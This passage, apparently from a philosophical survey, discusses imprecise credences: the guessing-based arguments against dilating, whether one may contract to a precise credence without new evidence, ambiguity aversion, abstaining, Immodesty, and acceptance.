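### Other assumptions

Builes and colleagues assume that your confidence ordering is "superfine", meaning that whenever you give a proposition any confidence, you can divide the possibilities into finitely many parts, each of which you find less likely than that proposition. This requires infinitely many propositions. They point out that theories defining credences by betting need similarly fine distinctions between bets.

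Horowitz's example of Tim shows what goes wrong without a rich stock of propositions. Tim has opinions only about whether it is raining, and is more confident that it is. Every function that gives rain a probability above 0.5 fits this comparison, so on the Comparative View his credence is (0.5, 1]. But a precise credence of 0.8 would license the same guess, so moving from 0.8 to (0.5, 1] wouldn't change his guess. A comparativist can reply that these aren't two different states for Tim. Someone who thinks that credences are more than comparisons will say that he has dilated, and that the guessing account gives him no reason not to.

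For most particular cases, though, the argument doesn't need a superfine ordering. One fair coin was enough to show what is wrong with moving from a credence of 0.4 in rain to [0.3, 0.7]. Only the claim that dilating is *always* irrational needs the infinite stock.

The argument also depends less on comparativism than one might expect. Suppose you prefer the committee picture but accept the licensing rule as a rule about members. If p and p* differ on any proposition, we can choose a coin whose probability of heads lies between the two probabilities they assign to it. Provided p and p* assign the same probability to heads, the proposition is more probable than heads on one and less probable on the other. *Do credences model guesses?* (Horowitz 2024) explores another foundation, on which credences model our dispositions to guess. On that view, two different states would unsurprisingly license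 different guesses.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl challenge the idea of an incomplete ordering. They defend the general principle that, roughly, if two things are not equally F, one of them is more F. They argue that this principle, with some further premises, implies that everyone has real-valued credences in every proposition in which they are confident to any degree. Nobody could then dilate in Builes and colleagues' sense, because there would be no incomplete ordering to move to. Many philosophers reject the principle, although semanticists widely assume it.

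A defender of imprecise credences might instead reject the licensing rule. Some think that an imprecise person has a single precise credence, but that it is indeterminate which one. It would then be indeterminate which guesses her state licenses. Since p is one of the candidates, it would not be definitely true that dilating adds any guesses. Builes and colleagues suggest that people who hold this view should take the rule to say that you must guess P over Q if you are determinately more confident in P, and that otherwise you may guess either. This restores the proof, but their opponents can reject the permission to guess either. They can say that there is no fact about whether you may guess rain, which is different from saying that you may.

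### The account in *Guesswork*

Princeton University Press is due to release Horowitz's *Guesswork* (2027) on 13 April 2027, according to the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. In 2026 Horowitz circulated two chapters and a summary, which describes chapter 8 as applying guessing to imprecise credences. The bibliography also lists an unpublished manuscript by Kerbel, "Guessing with Imprecise Credences". Kerbel (2024) lists related talks on scoring guesses and on the Principal Principle.

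The circulated chapters change the account so that every question has exactly two options, and a guess counts for or against your accuracy only if one option is true and the other false. If it is a rainy Tuesday and you have to choose between "it is raining" and "it is Tuesday", you deserve no credit for a true answer, because you couldn't have given a false one.

Limiting questions to two options doesn't weaken the argument, because the proof that M licenses extra guesses uses only such questions. The limit also ensures that your state licenses a guess only if some member of your representor does. With three options, the licensing rule can oddly allow a guess that no member licenses. Suppose one member gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Neither member makes C the most probable, yet you may guess C, because neither A nor B is more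 probable than C according to both members.

Horowitz argues that the other change, counting a question only when exactly one option is true, doesn't affect how you should guess. The possibility that P and Q are both true adds equally to your credence in each, so you are more confident in P than in Q exactly when you find P without Q more likely than Q without P. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.4 and a fair coin is tossed independently of the weather. Heads without rain then has a probability of 0.3 and rain without heads has 0.2, so if the question counts, heads is the true answer with a probability of 0.6. The same reasoning applies to every member of a representor, so imprecise states license the same guesses as before.

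Horowitz also ranks states by their accuracy on a question that counts. Licensing only the true answer is best, licensing both answers comes next, and licensing only the false answer is worst. On this ranking, you can't rule out that dilating would make you more accurate. In the rain example, you think there is a 0.3 chance that staying at 0.4 will put you at the top instead of the middle, and a 0.2 chance that it will put you at the bottom instead. If the middle were nearly as good as the top, dilating would look like the better choice. Horowitz mentions the alternative of treating the top and the middle as equally good, and leaves a full investigation for later.

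The original argument avoids this problem because it depends on how likely your actual answer is to be true. Horowitz supports the ranking by imagining that you send someone to take a quiz with only this question. You would rather send someone who is certain to answer correctly than someone who might answer either way. If we judge accuracy by the answers people would actually give, the argument against dilating still works after the revision. If we instead evaluate the whole set of answers that a state licenses, we have to say how much worse each position in the ranking is than the one above it, and the account provides no numbers for that.

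## Is it acceptable to become precise without new evidence?

Take the rain example in reverse. Your credence in rain is [0.3, 0.7] and you are thinking of settling on 0.4, which would stop you guessing rain over heads on a fair coin. Relative to a member of your representor that gives rain 0.7, this would rule out the better answer and so make you less likely to answer truly, but relative to a member that gives rain 0.4, it would rule out the worse answer.

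Builes and colleagues argue that you never have an accuracy-based reason not to contract from an imprecise credal state M to p, one of its members. To have such a reason, you must think that on some question M gives you a better chance of a true answer than p does. You think this only if it holds according to every member of M. But according to p, the extra guesses that M licenses are less likely to be true than the ones p licenses. So there is no question on which M gives you a better chance according to every member.

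The argument assumes that you have a reason not to move only if the members agree. If one member were enough to rule out an option, the 0.7 member would rule out moving to 0.4, but the 0.4 member would also rule out staying in M. Each member, taken alone, favours moving from M to its own credence, and they disagree only about where you should go. You could insist on staying in M until they all favour the same move, but that gives special weight to your current state, which is what we were looking for a reason to do.

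You still can't adopt just any precise credence. If you went from [0.3, 0.7] to 0.9 for rain, you would have to guess rain over heads on a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads, even though heads is more probable than rain according to every member of your original set. The argument also doesn't show that you should contract, since each particular credence you could contract to is a bad choice according to some members.

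Builes and colleagues explain the difference between dilating and contracting using the example of two friends planning an evening. Picky likes little besides Cheerios and baseball. Anything-Goes would be happy with a dance party, a trek in the jungle or a few hours in the library. Anything-Goes can let Picky choose, but Picky has good reason not to let Anything-Goes choose. Similarly, someone in an imprecise state has no objection to contracting, which removes some of the guesses available to her, while someone in a precise state objects to dilating, which adds guesses that she considers worse.

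The analogy fits the formal argument, but it makes imprecision sound more comfortable than it is. Anything-Goes likes all the options, but a person who has no idea which of two wires to cut doesn't like both of them.

### Different conclusions from the same evidence

Suppose two people have the same evidence about alien life and both have a credence of [0, 1]. One may settle on 0.1 and the other on 0.9. Each will then expect the other's credence to be much less accurate than her own, and neither will have an accuracy-based reason to return to [0, 1], because that would be dilating. Delia couldn't rationally change her credence from 0.1 to 0.9, but if she had started at [0, 1], she could have adopted 0.9 because it would be fun.

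Builes and colleagues expect many people to find this very unintuitive, but they point out a possible benefit. Their example is a "superbaby", a perfect reasoner who has just come into the world with no evidence about anything. She arguably has no right to be confident that her senses are reliable. If her credence that they are reliable covers every value between 0 and 1, ordinary experience won't narrow this range. Suppose she has an experience that is nine times as likely if her senses are reliable as if they aren't. A starting value of 0.5 rises to 0.9, but a starting value of 0.01 rises only to about 0.08. Because some starting values are arbitrarily close to 0, the updated values still cover everything between 0 and 1.

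If a newborn may make her imprecise credences precise without new evidence, she can adopt a fairly high credence that her senses are reliable and then learn from experience in the usual way. Builes and colleagues admit that she could just as rationally adopt a low one. So she can rationally escape scepticism, but she has no argument that would persuade another newborn who had adopted the low credence.

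Schoenfield (2023), in *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, takes a similar approach to beliefs that people owe to their upbringing. She regards a belief as formed arbitrarily if which belief a person ends up with is independent of the truth. Suppose one fair coin determines whether a wall is red or blue, and a second determines which colour it appears to be. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that the wall is red has a reason not to let its appearance sway her, because under squared error she expects a penalty of 0.25 if she stays at 0.5, and 0.34 if the second coin sends her to 0.8 or 0.2.

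Schoenfield then imagines being a prospective graduate student with no opinion on how the brain encodes smells. A professor predicts that she will favour one theory if she goes to Columbia and reject it if she goes to Arizona, although students in both places read the same articles. Her credence in the theory isn't 0.5, because learning that one supporting study had a slightly larger sample wouldn't make her favour it. Does accuracy give her a reason to avoid being swayed?

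Schoenfield looks for such a reason by comparing her undecided state with a precise credence c from her range, and rejects the candidates one by one:

- The undecided state can't be more accurate than c whether or not the theory is true, because then nobody should ever have a credence of c.
- If it is more accurate in only one of those cases, she would have to think that case the likelier one, and she has no such opinion.
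- It can't have higher expected accuracy according to every member of her representor, because one of them has the credence c and expects c to do at least as well.
- Familiar rules that ignore her credences, such as choosing the option with the best worst case, would give the same advice to people with different precise credences, so they couldn't tell each of them to stay put.

This argument uses accuracy scores, so the case for contraction doesn't depend on the guessing account. But it is an argument by elimination, and Schoenfield acknowledges there may be reasons she hasn't considered.

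The last step applies this to a belief she already holds, that people aren't reincarnated. She thinks she would have believed otherwise if she had grown up in a different community. When she sets aside this belief and the others that came with it, she finds that she has no opinion, which gives her no accuracy-based reason to abandon her original belief. The result would be different if setting those beliefs aside left her with a credence of 0.5. She gives the example of solving a logic problem while drunk and then remembering that only half of her drunken answers turn out to be right, in which case she should give up her answer.

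Schoenfield's view of doubt fits the asymmetry, although setting aside a firm belief might seem like dilating, which the guessing account forbids. She says that doubt happens to us, and that someone who relies on a belief has no accuracy-based reason to start doubting it. Her view may not comfort someone who worries that their religion is an accident of birth, because, as she says, the same state of doubt would also permit them to believe in reincarnation.

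Bernard Williams argued that people can't decide what to believe, in part because beliefs aim at truth. In *Belief and Evidence*, Schultheis (2018) had reached the related conclusion that this leaves open the possibility of believing at will when credences are imprecise.

### Three restaurants

Contracting may not cost you any accuracy, but it can change what you do. Builes and colleagues discuss a choice between three restaurants. You know that one of A and B is amazing and the other terrible, but not which is which, and you know that C is very good. Suppose an amazing meal is worth 10, a terrible one 0 and a meal at C 5.5, and your credence that A is the amazing restaurant is [0.4, 0.6]. The expected values are:

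| Probability that A is amazing | Restaurant A | Restaurant B | Restaurant C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |

Builes and colleagues favour a rule that forbids an action only if every member of your representor forbids it. Each restaurant is best according to some member, so you may go to any of them. If you contract to 0.6, you have to go to A. You were already free to go there, so contracting hasn't led you to do anything you had a reason to avoid.

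Other decision theories include ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities. In a simple version, you must choose the option with the highest minimum expected value. The minimum is 4 for A, 4 for B and 5.5 for C, so you must go to C. After contracting to 0.6, you must go to A. In your original state, you would see this as giving up a sure 5.5 for something that might be worth only 4. So if you are averse to ambiguity, you have a practical reason not to contract.

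Builes and colleagues reject ambiguity aversion but leave the argument against it to other work. They also suggest that if A is worth the risk at 0.6, the details of the case will probably make it seem sensible at [0.4, 0.6] too. That is doubtful with the numbers above, where A may be better than C by 0.5 or worse by 1.5.

The ambiguity-averse defender has to accept a separation between the accuracy of her credences and what Allan Gibbard calls their guidance value, roughly how well they help her get what she wants. Builes and colleagues think this is tolerable, because accuracy never requires her to contract and so never conflicts with guidance value. But the strength of her reason not to contract depends on the decisions her credence will affect. If her opinion about alien life will never affect anything she does, she has no practical reason not to settle on 0.9.

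She might try to close the gap by being equally cautious when she guesses. Suppose her credence in rain is [0.3, 0.7] and she always picks the answer with the higher minimum probability. Between rain and heads on a fair coin, she must guess heads, because the minimum is 0.3 for rain and 0.5 for heads. If she contracted her credence in rain to 0.6, she would have to guess rain. So on this question she has a reason not to contract that concerns truth.

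But she must also guess heads when the alternative is no rain. Against coins, she guesses like someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, which makes her worse at guessing overall. Suppose her exam question will pair a coin with either rain or no rain, with equal probability, and every weighting of the coin is equally likely. Whether or not it rains, her chance of choosing a true answer is 60.5%, and it would be 62.5% if she contracted to 0.5. So if she has to choose a credence before seeing the question, she should contract by her own cautious rule.

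### Leaving the answer blank

Builes and colleagues consider a different amendment, which Alejandro Pérez Carballo suggested. Perhaps an imprecise person should sometimes refuse to guess. If so, contracting would make her answer questions she would rather leave blank.

"Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily" objects that allowing you to abstain from guessing would undermine the case for precise credences. Suppose you have to guess whether it will snow in New York in September or in July. Both are very unlikely, but you will pick September, which shows that you are more confident in it. If you may abstain, and a false answer is worse than none, you will probably leave the question blank. For example, if a true answer is worth 1, a false one -0.25 and abstaining 0, you should abstain whenever both options have a probability below 0.2. You could then change your credence in July snow from 0.001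 to 0.1 without changing any of your guesses about it, so the guessing account would no longer give you a reason to keep your original credence.

The same problem affects Horowitz's earlier argument that credences should obey the laws of probability, which also uses forced choices between unlikely options. Part of that argument is that you should never guess a contradiction when the alternative is merely improbable, like snow in July. Someone who can abstain never has to make that choice, so we may not be able to tell from her guesses whether she is more confident in the contradiction than in the snow.

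A defender could reserve abstention for people who cannot rank the two options. Precise people would then always have to answer, and the snow example would no longer be a problem. But the defender would have to explain why a blank is better than an answer. If the reason is that a false answer is worse than none, it applies equally to a precise person who finds both options unlikely.

### Does having no opinion commit you to anything?

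Builes and colleagues doubt that any better measure of accuracy will make imprecise states recommend themselves, although they say they have no proof. They argue that beliefs recommend themselves because they are commitments. If you believe that it is raining and you want true beliefs, you will want to keep that one. A precise credence also commits you to regarding some things as more likely than others. But an imprecise credence, on their account, is partly a lack of such commitments. In that respect it is like having no intention either to go to Paris or to stay at home, which doesn't rule out anything, whereas intending to go rules out intending to stay.

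Becoming precise without new evidence seems acceptable if imprecision is only a gap in your confidence ordering. But your existing commitments still hold, so you can't move from a credence of [0.3, 0.7] to 0.9.

However, many defenders of imprecise credences follow Levi and Joyce in thinking that unspecific evidence *requires* them, so an imprecise credence is more than a gap in someone's opinions. Someone who holds [0.4, 0.6] for this reason believes that her evidence requires imprecision, and she contradicts that belief if she settles on 0.6. Builes and colleagues mention that someone might have such a commitment about her evidence, but say it isn't clear how it could rule out a precise credence on grounds of accuracy.

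The defender of imprecise credences can reply that contracting is perhaps wrong because it goes beyond the evidence, even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. Schoenfield concluded in 2017 that if imprecise credences are ever rational in the cases their defenders describe, rationality can demand more than an interest in accuracy would warrant. This is probably the defender's best answer, but she must then give up explaining every norm of belief by accuracy and say on other grounds why one should stay within what the evidence supports.

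### Must a rational state regard itself as the best?

In the chapters of *Guesswork* that she circulated in 2026, Horowitz argues for a strict form of Immodesty, on which a rational person must regard her own credences as more accurate than any others. She begins with David Lewis's analogy of a consumer magazine, whose advice would be inconsistent if it recommended a rival magazine that disagreed with it about toasters. Similarly, you shouldn't regard other credences as more accurate than your own.

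That leaves room for a weaker requirement, on which your credences need only be among the best. Horowitz objects that this "seems to permit arbitrary changes of belief". If you regarded believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't as equally accurate, you could switch between them at will. She also thinks you should suspend judgement in such a case, and that if two credences look equally good, one between them should look better. She cites a proof by Catrin Campbell-Moore and Ben Levinstein that, for distance-based measures of accuracy, the weaker requirement leads to the strict one if credences closer to the truth are always more accurate.

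Contracting is an arbitrary change of belief, but Horowitz's objection doesn't count against it if strict Immodesty applies to every rational state. The objection then counts against being imprecise, and not against the conclusion that she helped to defend in 2022. Someone in M doesn't regard M as better than its member p, so she violates strict Immodesty before she makes any change. If she contracted to p, she would satisfy it, as long as her credences cover enough propositions. Horowitz even finds it plausible that a state is a belief or credence only if the person in it regards it as uniquely best, which, taken literally, would mean that imprecise credences aren't credences.

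She doesn't draw that conclusion. She notes that formal accounts of accuracy usually fail to make imprecise states immodest, and says that perhaps we shouldn't expect people with incomplete opinions to be immodest.

This exemption has some support, because most of the case against the weaker requirement doesn't apply to it. A person who contracts can't switch back and forth, since once she is precise she has a reason to keep her new credence. Suspending judgement isn't an alternative, because she has already done that in M. Nor is there a better compromise between M and p, since a narrower range won't be an improvement according to every member of M. But her choice of precise credence is still arbitrary. Nothing about [0.4, 0.6] favours 0.6 over 0.4, and anyone who finds that intolerable needs either a reason beyond accuracy or a rule against having the range in the first place.

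### Acting on a number without believing it

One reason to contract is that you have to act, and imprecise credences often don't determine what you should do. Elga objects to them with a pair of bets. Suppose your credence in rain is [0.1, 0.8]. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. If you take both, you are sure to gain $5. But if you may act on any member of your representor, you may turn down both, because the first bet has an expected value of −$5 at 0.8 and the second has an expected value of −$7.50 at 0.1. Elga thinks it would be irrational to refuse both. No precise credence would allow it, so contracting would solve the problem.

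Sarah Moss proposes a solution that lets you stay imprecise. When you act, you *identify* with one precise credence in your range and do what it recommends. You may identify with a different one later without new evidence, but people usually can't switch from one moment to the next. So you will normally take at least one of the bets.

In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz (2022) argues that to identify with a credence of 0.6 in rain is to *accept* that the probability of rain is 0.6. Accepting something means taking it for granted for some purpose, as a lawyer may take her client's innocence for granted in her work without believing in it. What you accept can depend on practical needs and vary with context. You can even accept a probability outside your credence range. If your partner won't help you look for your keys unless you both assume a 25% chance that they are in your office,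 you can accept that probability while your credence remains between 1% and 5%.

When you contract, by contrast, you change your credence itself. Suppose you only accept a probability of 0.6 that A is the amazing restaurant, and you go there. You still have no view about whether A is more likely than B to be the amazing one, and before your next outing you may accept 0.4 instead. If you had contracted to 0.6, you would think A was more likely and have an accuracy-based reason not to move to 0.4.

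Moss once wrote that the difference between the credence you identify with and the one you have is "a distinction without a difference". Lennertz disagrees, because on his account your imprecise credence stays the same whichever number you identify with. Defenders of imprecise credences should agree with him. If Moss were right, a person who changed which number she identified with would be jumping between precise credences without new evidence, which nearly everyone in this debate considers irrational.

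Acceptance can therefore provide some of the benefits that make contracting attractive, but it can't replace contracting for the newborn reasoner. She could accept that her senses are reliable and act accordingly. Her credence that they are reliable would still cover everything between 0 and 1, and no amount of ordinary experience would narrow it.
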